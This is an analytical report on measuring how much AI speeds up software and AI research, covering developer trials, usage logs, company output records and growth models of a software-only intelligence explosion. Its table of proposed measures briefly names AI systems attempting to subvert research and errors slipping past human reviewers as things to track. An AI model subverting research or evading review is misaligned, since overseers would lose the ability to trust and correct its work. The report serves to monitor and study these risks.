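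An outside analysis supports the view that the missing tasks matter. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup across METR's data, but 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. Developers could therefore tell to some extent where AI would help. But the analysis covers only the tasks they submitted, so it can't measure the effect on those they held back.

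METR's pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 also contributed to the problem by making it easier to refuse work without AI. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers drop the tasks that go badly without AI, the remaining ones make work without AI look faster than it is. Others struggled to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. In the first trial, developers completed issues one at a time, which METR thinks may have hidden the gains from running several agents.

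METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially. What the developers told METR supports this, as does the selection, which probably makes the measured speedup smaller than the true one. The intervals alone don't establish this, since both include zero effect.

METR is considering several changes to the design. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back the ones they dislike, but the result would then measure uplift only on tasks the researchers chose. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would reduce selection bias in the tasks, but it would increase bias in who takes part, and METR would need more developers to detect the same effect.

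These problems also make it harder to test estimates made from the logs. METR's transcript note proposes checking whether the time savings factor predicts the uplift found in a trial, which would be a much stronger test than 34 human estimates. But the people with the highest factors rely most on AI, so they are probably the hardest to recruit for a trial that requires them to work without it.

### When users and tools change along with the models

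The errors in measuring uplift at one moment are unlikely to stay the same over time, so the trend may be wrong too. Suppose people use AI for two kinds of work, with uplift factors of 2 and 10, and divide their time with AI equally between them. Their overall factor is 6. If they learn to spend 80% of that time on the second kind, the overall factor rises to 8.4, even though the model hasn't changed.

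The estimated time that tasks would take a person can fall even as models improve. Anthropic (2026) compared Claude.ai conversations from November 2025 and February 2026. The estimate for the average task fell by about two minutes, from roughly three hours, even though Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 between the two samples and Opus 4.6 around the time of the second. New users were bringing more casual questions, personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total, and coding was moving from Claude.ai to the API.

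That move also makes task length on the API harder to track. Claude Code splits a coding job into many small requests, and Anthropic's system labels each as a separate task, so the average logged task could become shorter even while users hand over larger projects. Prices and usage limits can also change which tasks appear in the logs. In February, users chose the more expensive Opus models more often for tasks associated with higher wages. If Anthropic made Opus cheaper, people would probably use it for simpler tasks too, and its average logged task would become easier.

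Users also get better at using the tools, or the ones who get little out of them leave. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about five percentage points higher than newer users. The difference was about three points when Anthropic compared people doing the same kind of task, and about four when it also allowed for the model, country and type of use. Anthropic can't see the people who stopped using Claude, so it doesn't know how much of the difference comes from learning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that Claude does more work per instruction for people who know more about the subject. If a company's experts adopt Claude Code a few months after its beginners, the work done per instruction could rise without any change in the model.

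Usage also varies with the calendar. Anthropic (2026) found that work-related requests fall at weekends and that tax questions surge around filing deadlines, so a comparison between one week in November and one in February will include some of these differences. The judge may change too. Between its September 2025 and January 2026 reports, Anthropic switched from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 for classifying conversations.

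The trend within a single company is easier to interpret, because the staff and their work change less. Anthropic compared 200,000 of its own Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. On average, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2, while human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Claude's rating of task complexity rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. Better models are a natural explanation, but the share of sessions spent building new features also rose from 14% to 37%, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could reflect changes in how teams used the tool.

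Researchers could remove some of these effects by following the same people over time, comparing similar tasks and having one judge reassess all the old transcripts. Users would still choose different tasks within each category as the models improved. An AI developer could avoid that problem by randomly giving some users a new model and others the previous one, without telling them which, and asking both groups to bring tasks they had chosen beforehand. Nobody would have to work without AI, so fewer people should refuse to take part. The experiment would measure the improvement from one model to the next, which is what researchers need to estimate a trend, but only on work people already give to AI.

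## Records of output from firms and AI developers

Companies can count merged code, software releases and finished research tasks without estimating how long each would have taken by hand. This avoids one source of error found in logs of AI use, and many of these records predate AI coding tools. But like the logs, the counts measure the joint work of people and AI, and they can change for reasons unrelated to the models.

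Suppose a team merges 37.5% more pull requests a month after adopting an AI tool. If people worked 10% more and put 20% less work into each pull request, that would explain the whole increase (1.1 / 0.8 = 1.375). To attribute the increase to the tool, researchers have to rule out such changes and show that output wasn't already rising. Even if the tool did cause the increase, people may be using the same model more rather than using a better one. A better model may also barely change the count if reviewers are already at capacity.

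### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

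The company let developers decide when to start using AI, and those who started early were already more productive. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after they first used Cursor or Claude Code. They then subtracted the change in output among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months, a method known as difference-in-differences. This method assumes that adopters' output would have changed as much as their colleagues' did if they hadn't started using AI. Adopters' output showed no upward trend before they started, which supports this assumption but doesn't prove it.

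| Comparison | Pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| April 2026 with January–April 2025, unadjusted | 2.09 times as many |
| Each developer with their own past, at April 2026 levels of AI use | 1.72 times |
| The same, adjusting for anything that affected all developers in a given month | 1.46 times |

The researchers take 1.46 as their main estimate. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI, gave smaller average effects of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The evidence for the direction of the effect is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size.

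The main estimate probably leaves out part of the gain from better models. Its monthly adjustment removes the effects of changes that reach everyone at once, such as a new company policy, and a new model also reaches everyone at about the same time. The unadjusted figure includes that gain, but also the effects of everything else that changed at the company.

A public target also gives people a reason to inflate the count, but he and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall. None of these checks measures how much the added code achieved, and AI tools can write more lines than a person would for the same job.

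Quality is harder to judge because the company changed how it checked code. The share of pull requests that developers eventually merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. But the share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests merged in 2026 had often passed different checks from those merged in 2025, so a stable merge rate is weak evidence about quality. The share of reversals is better evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but it wouldn't capture slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

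Conditions at the company were also unusually favourable to AI tools. It did not limit spending on them, and much of its code was recent. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. He and colleagues consider their results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

### From code to software that people use

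Developers save small sets of changes as commits, combine commits into pull requests, and eventually package a project as a numbered release, so a merged pull request is only an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, through the later stages of production. It compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work under the developer's supervision; and agents that work alone and return a finished pull request.

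For autocomplete and supervised agents, the researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. This avoids comparing adopters with people who were using AI privately, but anything else that changed between the two years could look like an effect of the tool. People may also try new tools when they begin a busy period. To estimate these biases, the researchers applied the method to two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. After people adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, commits showed a lasting rise of 23%, part of which may be a real benefit. Commits rose by 109% after people adopted supervised agents, so these biases probably explain only a small part of that increase.

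The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Independent agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 30% |

The paper's headline figures, 180% more commits and 30% more releases, are the sums in the last column. They add increases among people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 to increases among people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group of developers achieved the full increase. The total for releases leaves out any contribution from independent agents because the researchers couldn't isolate it. It also covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, a small minority of the sample.

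These figures are averages of each developer's percentage change, so occasional programmers count as much as full-time ones. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but total output rises by only 11%. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. The increase in total commits was therefore probably well below 180%. Demirer and colleagues still found the same decline from code to releases among developers with different levels of activity.

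App stores provide a rough check on whether the extra software reaches users. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and the number of new Chrome extensions more than doubled over a similar period. On Google's Play Store, the number of new apps recovered modestly after a long decline. Yet the total use of each month's new apps over their first three months did not rise in any of these stores. Use of iPhone apps was measured by the number of ratings, because Apple doesn't publish downloads. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

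This part of the study has no control group. Many of the new apps may be poor, or users may not have time to find and try them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart. App stores also leave out software that companies build for themselves, including nearly everything an AI developer would use to speed up its own research.

### Why output can lag behind capability

The drop from commits to releases doesn't mean that the models' coding ability is an illusion. Demirer and colleagues explain it with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human work, such as review, that extra code can't easily replace. If output at one stage rises by a factor G, output at the next rises by

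G′ = [0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3)

The numbers come from fitting the model to the autocomplete results. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula at each later stage gives increases of 55% in files, 30% in commits, 19% in pull requests, 13% in projects and 9.1% in releases, close to the measured increases.

If lines of code rose without limit instead, releases would rise by only 9.4% under the formula. So if this model is right, release counts would barely differ between a tool that triples the amount of code and one that writes unlimited code instantly. Agents can raise releases by more than 9.4% because they also help with later stages. The researchers fitted the model to only five results, and it assumes that people don't move time from coding to review, which they surely would. The true limit is probably higher, but release counts will still understate progress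 in coding as long as people are needed at the later stages.

Counts closer to the code rise more when models improve, but it is hard to prove that a particular model caused a rise. Demirer and colleagues examined people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The tool's effect on their commits stayed fairly stable during mid-2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Early autocomplete users, whose tool kept the same model throughout, saw no such rise. This suggests that better models contributed more to the rise than practice did.

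He and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion. Output at their company also rose around the new releases, but so did AI use. When they pretended that a new model had come out in August 2025, they estimated an effect as large as for the real releases. August was an imperfect choice because Anthropic released Opus 4.1 that month. Even so, the result is a reason not to attribute a rise in output to whichever model came out just before it.

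### What AI developers report about themselves

AI developers' internal records are more relevant to whether AI is speeding up AI research, but outsiders usually see only the totals that companies choose to publish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. It also reports that engineers produce about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025.

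The share of code that Claude writes doesn't show how much faster the work became. If engineers used to write 100 lines a day and now write 20 while Claude writes 80, Claude's share is 80% but output hasn't changed. If they still write 100 and Claude adds 400, the share is the same but output is five times as high. An eightfold rise in code with an 80% share would mean that the amount engineers write themselves had risen by up to 60%. That seems unlikely, so Claude's share may be well above 80%. The higher figure in the headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* would fit better. An eightfold increase in code need not mean an eightfold increase in useful work, especially since human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic too, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

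*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Alphabet, Google's parent company, as reporting that AI generates 50% of Google's new code. Such a share depends partly on whether it includes autocomplete suggestions that a programmer accepted and then edited.

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It rates the company's AI research and development on Epoch AI's six-level scale, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, AI at AL3 "collaborates" by doing large parts of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5.

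Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the measurement again relies on AI judges, here to rate autonomy instead of human time. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. As with judged task lengths, errors in the ratings would distort the trend if they changed between February and August.

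Even with perfect ratings, the index would exaggerate changes in pace because it counts work that has crossed a threshold. Suppose the degree of automation across tasks follows a bell curve that moves upwards at a steady speed. If the share at AL4 or above rises from 1% to 26% in six months, it would reach about 85% after another six months and over 99% after six more. The index's growth would appear to speed up and then slow down, although the curve moved at the same speed throughout. Claude's share also rises if agents take on experiments that nobody would otherwise have run.

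OpenAI published an update in early September on its attempts to automate research, as Ghaffary noted in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The update, *Research acceleration* (2026), states that by OpenAI's own measurements it now has an "automated research intern", defined as a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). People therefore often helped with the tasks that OpenAI's data counts as completed, whereas models in METR's tests succeed without human help.

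### Why the figures can't be compared

Outsiders can look for traces of AI in the code that developers publish. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) examined the public repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the period it covers, 17% of pull requests contained traceable AI use. This is a minimum, because developers can submit AI-written code that carries no trace of its origin. Public repositories may also be a poor guide to the private code in which companies develop their best models.

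| Source | What it counts | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Google | AI-generated code, as a share of new code | 50% |
| Anthropic, code | Code written by Claude, as a share of merged code | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Anthropic, index | R&D work at AL4, as a share of R&D work measured | 26% (August 2026) |
| OpenAI | Research tasks of a few days, with human direction | "Research intern" level reached (September 2026) |
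| *Comprehension Audits* | Pull requests with traces of AI, as a share of public pull requests | 17% |
| He and colleagues | Pull requests that one company labels as AI-written | About 90% (April 2026) |

Anthropic's two figures show how much the definition matters, since both describe the same company within a few months. An engineer who directs Claude closely and merges the code it writes adds to the first figure but not to the second. The gap between 50% at Google and over 80% at Anthropic could come from different counting rules, or from Google having a larger proportion of old code that is hard to change with AI tools, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's research is more automated. The business-software company in He and colleagues' study has the highest share in the table but doesn't develop frontier models.

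A shared list of tasks would remove some of these differences. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposes one, modelled on the database of job tasks that Anthropic uses to classify conversations. Companies could then report separately on tasks such as writing experiment code and choosing the next experiment. They would still need common rules for deciding how much of each task AI did and for weighting a five-minute task against a month-long one.

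### What could be tracked, and who could see it

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and the effects of that automation. Few count output directly. The table lists those that would add most to the records described so far.

| Quantity | What a change could indicate | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed test score | The pace of AI progress | Outsiders in part, companies more accurately |
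| Number and seniority of researchers | Falling numbers could mean more automation | Outsiders, from public sources |
| Computing power used for each research activity | A shift towards running AI models internally | Outsiders roughly, companies accurately |
| Computing power's share of research spending | AI replacing human labour | Companies |
| How researchers divide their time | Which work people have stopped doing | Companies, with time-tracking software |
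| Defects in AI-produced work, by amount of human review | Errors that get past reviewers | Companies |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | A growing need for oversight | Companies |
| Actions AI may take without human approval | More autonomy in practice | Companies |

Of these measures, the computing power needed to reach a given test score comes closest to measuring results. If it halves in a year, efficiency has doubled, however much code anyone wrote. This measure would not show whether AI or people found the improvements. Records of how researchers spend their time would help, because they could show people moving from writing code to choosing experiments and checking results.

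The spending and staffing measures are easier to collect but harder to interpret. A company that buys more chips raises computing power's share of its spending even if AI does none of the research. Headcount can grow as automation advances if the company expands quickly enough. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend interpreting the measures together. The data on defects would address the main weakness in He and colleagues' evidence on quality by showing whether AI-written code that no person reviewed failed more often than code a person had reviewed.

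Many of these quantities are commercially sensitive, and measuring some of them would require companies to monitor their staff. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report four of the measures to governments confidentially, including computing use and subversion attempts, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. The evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Anthropic has published part of the data on computing use, reporting that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July.

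Access to internal evidence also lets outsiders challenge how a company interprets it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR doubts that staff surveys give well-calibrated answers. It also objects that the company's argument overlooks the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic now plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could rate a random sample of the work behind the R&D Automation Index by hand to measure how far Claude's ratings differ from people's.

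## What each measure can show about a software-only singularity

In a software-only singularity, each improvement in AI software would make AI a more productive researcher, so the next improvement of the same proportional size would arrive sooner, even if the stock of computing hardware stayed fixed. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, call this a software intelligence explosion. It requires this acceleration as well as fast AI progress. Software here means everything except the hardware, including training methods, training data and the tools around a model.

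Even full automation of AI research doesn't guarantee a software-only singularity. Replacing every researcher with AI could speed up progress several-fold, but progress could then slow again as the easy improvements ran out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes automation from self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and hardware.

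### The growth condition

Let A be the level of AI software and R the amount of research input. A doubles when the same hardware can run twice as many copies of an AI system, or when the system becomes better by an amount that is equally useful for research. Economists commonly assume that

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

where k is a constant. λ measures how much extra research input speeds up progress, and is usually below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

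If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, doubling A doubles the research input. R is then proportional to A, and the formula becomes

growth rate of A = k′ × A^(λ − β)

with a new constant k′. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r = λ/β exceeds 1. Every doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

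| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 93% | 100% | 107% |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 22 months | 30 months | 42 months |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 1.5 months | 3 months | 6 months |

Taken literally, the formula with r at 1.2 produces infinitely many doublings in less than four years, which is why this is called a "singularity". Software on fixed hardware must have some limit, so r would eventually fall. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a paper from Forethought, the research organisation that also published Eth and Davidson's report, models this by lowering r a little with each doubling until it reaches zero at an assumed ceiling.

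The two outer cases are hard to tell apart at first. The second doubling takes 2.8 months in one and 3.2 months in the other, a difference of 0.4 months. The interval for WeirdML's time horizon trend, for example, was 2 months wide, from 3.8 to 5.8 months. Software would have improved many times over before anyone could see the difference in a trend measured with that precision.

Fortunately, researchers can estimate r while people still do most of the research. If software improves at a steady rate, growth in research input must exactly offset the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. It follows that

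r = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

If software doubles every 12 months and research input every 18 months, r is 1.5. The calculation needs both growth rates, and most of the measures in this report provide neither.

### Which part of the condition each measure informs

| Evidence | What it helps to estimate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons, from timed or judged task lengths | Which research tasks AI could take over | How much that would speed up research |
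| Capability indices inferred from model results | The joint effect of better software and more training compute | How much of the gain came from software |
| Logs of AI use | How much AI adds to R | Whether the added work improved AI software |
| Merged code and other output records | How much AI adds to R | Whether the added output improved AI software |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed test score | Growth of A | How much research the improvement required |
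| Staff numbers, spending and experimental compute | Growth of R from outside sources | AI's own contribution to R |

A doubled time horizon means that a model can complete longer tasks, not that A has doubled. How much this helps research depends on which tasks were slowing it down. If researchers spend most of the week waiting for experiments to finish, a model that can write a week's worth of code in an hour may barely change the pace of research.

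Time savings factors come closer to measuring R, but a factor of 4 in coding quadruples research input only if coding is all of research and the extra code is worth writing. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index and its share of AI-written code describe who or what did the work, but not how much better the next model became as a result.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow capabilities useful for improving algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. AI research could accelerate while ordinary firms' output hardly changed, so flat app-store use or release counts are poor evidence against feedback. Conversely, AI might improve quickly only at the parts of research that a program can score. Suppose training a model has two steps that each cost $50 million, and AI makes only one of them 100 times cheaper. The total falls to $50.5 million, and further progress on the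 cheaper step could save at most another $500,000. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of short-lived acceleration a growth spurt, and a chart that ended halfway through one would look like the start of a singularity.

### Faster progress without feedback

Time horizons lengthen with more training compute as well as with better software. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the staff of leading AI developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If either kind of growth speeds up, AI progress can speed up too, without any contribution from AI.

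Suppose software efficiency triples every year and training compute grows fourfold, so effective compute, their product, grows twelvefold. A developer then raises more money and increases its training compute eightfold in a year, so effective compute grows 24-fold. If each doubling of effective compute lengthens the time horizon by the same proportion, the time horizon's doubling time falls by 22%. Faster hiring could have a similar effect by speeding up growth in R. A judge whose errors change with task length could also produce the same fall in the measured doubling time without any real acceleration.

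Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most careful test for a change of pace. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of capability, then compared how well each curve predicted the following six months. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. On three of the measures (the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, and an index of mathematics benchmarks), progress since 2023 had clearly accelerated compared with a straight line.

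Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions for those three. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. That pattern suggests that a new training method raised the pace once, whereas feedback would keep raising it. But several curves that bend upwards continuously predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't establish a precise growth rate, and its analysis doesn't rule out feedback.

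The fourth measure, an index based on a newer version of WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The index also covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers can train models intensively. Epoch AI's result is good evidence of faster progress in those fields, but weaker evidence about work that is hard to check, including much of AI research.

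A jump in research input can also look like self-sustaining acceleration. In the case with r at 0.8, if automation suddenly multiplied research input by ten, software progress would become 2.5 times as fast, and the doubling time would fall from three months to 1.2. Each later doubling would then take 7% longer than the last. Progress would stay more than twice as fast as before for about four months, and somewhat faster for about two years, although r would never exceed 1. A company testing whether AI had doubled the pace of progress would therefore need to track the pace for much longer than a few months, and a bigger jump could produce a misleading result even in a longer test.

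Such a jump might matter as much as feedback for anyone preparing for fast AI progress. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling after full automation took a month, software would improve about 30-fold within a year even if r were only 0.7. They suggest that companies commit in advance not to let software progress exceed a set pace, such as five times the recent rate, without specific precautions. Companies could apply such a limit without knowing r.

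Feedback can also exist before anyone notices faster progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number similar to the average number of people each infected person infects in an epidemic. If the number is above 1, improvements grow from one development cycle to the next, even if progress is still slow. The paper adds that when developers share improvements, the number can be above 1 for AI research as a whole but below 1 for every developer, so the feedback could be missing from one company's records.

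### Forethought's estimate of r

Eth and Davidson's best-measured example is image recognition. They rely on an Epoch AI analysis that compared the fall in compute needed to train image-recognition systems with the number of researchers publishing in the field. The central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The same analysis gave 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data needed in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson consider these four fields less relevant to current AI.

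They then raise their estimate of r to include gains that training efficiency leaves out. They think fine-tuning and better tools, which add to what a model can do after its main training, could increase r by up to a factor of two. Improvements in capability, as opposed to efficiency, might double it again. Their best guess becomes roughly 1 to 4. Those historical gains occurred while hardware was growing quickly, so they lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion under these conditions at 30–60%.

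Forethought's later paper shows the adjustments more explicitly, starting with the same 1.4. It doubles this to 2.8 because more efficient training can also produce a more capable model. The factor of two is a compromise between about 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and about 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Improvements made after training raise the estimate to about 4, and accounting for fixed compute then lowers it. In the paper's median scenario, progress speeds up at first, then begins to slow after training efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten.

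Only the estimate of 1.4 comes directly from data, and its range includes values below the threshold of 1. The upward and downward adjustments are each larger than the gap between 1.4 and 1, so whether the final estimate exceeds the threshold depends mainly on judgement. Eth and Davidson's final range of 0.5 to 2 is centred on 1 on a logarithmic scale.

Counting only researchers probably also makes the starting figure too high, because it attributes to them improvements that also required more experiments. If software efficiency triples in a year while the number of researchers doubles, r appears to be about 1.6. If compute for experiments also tripled, and counts for half of research input, r falls to about 1.2.

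### Would scarce compute stop the feedback?

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. In a software-only singularity, the number of AI researchers grows while the hardware available for experiments stays the same. Sceptics argue that experiments would soon limit progress, however many AI systems were designing them.

Forethought's growth model includes compute by setting research input to

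R = L^α × K^(1−α)

leaving out constants, where L is cognitive labour and K is compute for experiments. If K is fixed and L grows with A, then R grows only as A^α, and r becomes λα/β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, an α of 0.5 halves r from 1.2 to 0.6. Each doubling then takes 15% longer than the last instead of 7% less time.

But better software also reduces the compute needed for a given experiment. If a doubling of A lets researchers run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, both parts of the research input double and r returns to 1.2. Much of the dispute is therefore about how large useful experiments have to be. The number of experiments can grow quickly on fixed hardware if researchers can learn what they need from small models, but if they have to test ideas at close to the size of the best models, they will mostly use more efficient training to run larger tests.

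Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, considers a stronger version of the objection. It comes from an Epoch AI post that borrows a formula economists use for labour and capital. Applied to AI research, with both inputs set to 1 today and given equal weight, the formula is

pace of progress = [0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

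The number ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so unlimited labour can't raise the pace above 2^(−1/ρ) times today's. When ρ is zero, the formula reduces to the one above with α at 0.5, and more labour can raise the pace without limit.

| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with 100,000 times the labour | Maximum pace |
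|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 4.9 times | 5.5 times | 5.7 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 20 times | 32 times |
| 0 | 32 times | 316 times | No maximum |

The Epoch AI post used a ρ of about −0.4, based on American manufacturing. Other industries have values of roughly −1.2 to −0.15, according to Forethought, which would limit progress to between twice and 100 times today's pace. The limit would be lower if compute mattered more than labour. With compute at two-thirds of the weight, a ρ of −0.4 allows less than three times today's pace.

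Davidson doubts that these values apply to AI research. Economists usually estimate them from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, but an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. The data also cover increases in the number of workers, not in how fast they think or how good their ideas are. Studies over longer periods find values closer to zero, possibly because firms eventually reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. AI researchers could do the same by stopping failing experiments early, finding bugs before a run starts, or concentrating on methods that need little compute.

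He also thinks a maximum of less than ten times today's pace is implausible, given how much unlimited expert labour could improve. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers and his own reasoning, and accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in the low maximum. He has more evidence for his reply about large experiments. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so researchers could run fewer and fewer experiments of nearly that size. If those experiments had been the main constraint, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

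His own range for ρ is −0.2 to 0. He argues that the exact value would make little difference early on, when AI adds between ten and 1,000 times the human research effort. The effect looks somewhat larger in the table, where the two ends of his range already differ by a factor of three at 1,000 times the labour, and by a factor of 16 at 100,000 times. He puts the chance of an explosion despite limited compute at 10–40%, where an explosion means a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware. That definition is more demanding than the one in his report with Eth, so the lower odds don't necessarily mean he had become more sceptical.

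Limited hardware could reduce the benefit of new algorithms as well as slow the search for them. Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that past algorithmic improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. If that is a basic property of such improvements, algorithmic progress would stall once researchers had found the gains available at the current scale. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If hardware were fixed, they would have reason to look for algorithms that suit it. Historical data can't show which explanation is right, because compute grew throughout the period.

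A new model can take months to train, which is a further obstacle. Eth and Davidson argue that this would delay an explosion but not prevent it, provided developers used some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. But using gains to shorten training leaves less for improving models, so r would have to exceed 1 by a larger margin.

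### Splitting the feedback into three parts

The simple condition assumes that doubling A doubles research input once AI does the research. Cunningham and colleagues drop that assumption, which lets them apply the condition while people and AI work together. They express each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

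(return to research) × (response of research input to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1

The return to research, r, is again estimated as the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input. In the simple condition, the other two terms multiply to 1.

In their rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research input have both tripled every year, which makes the return to research 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises across models by 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). They assume that an equal gain in software efficiency has the same effect, so tripling it adds about seven points.

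In the past, adding people and hardware tripled research input each year. For AI to do this instead, those seven points on the index would have to triple research input. Each point, roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would have to raise it by about 15%.

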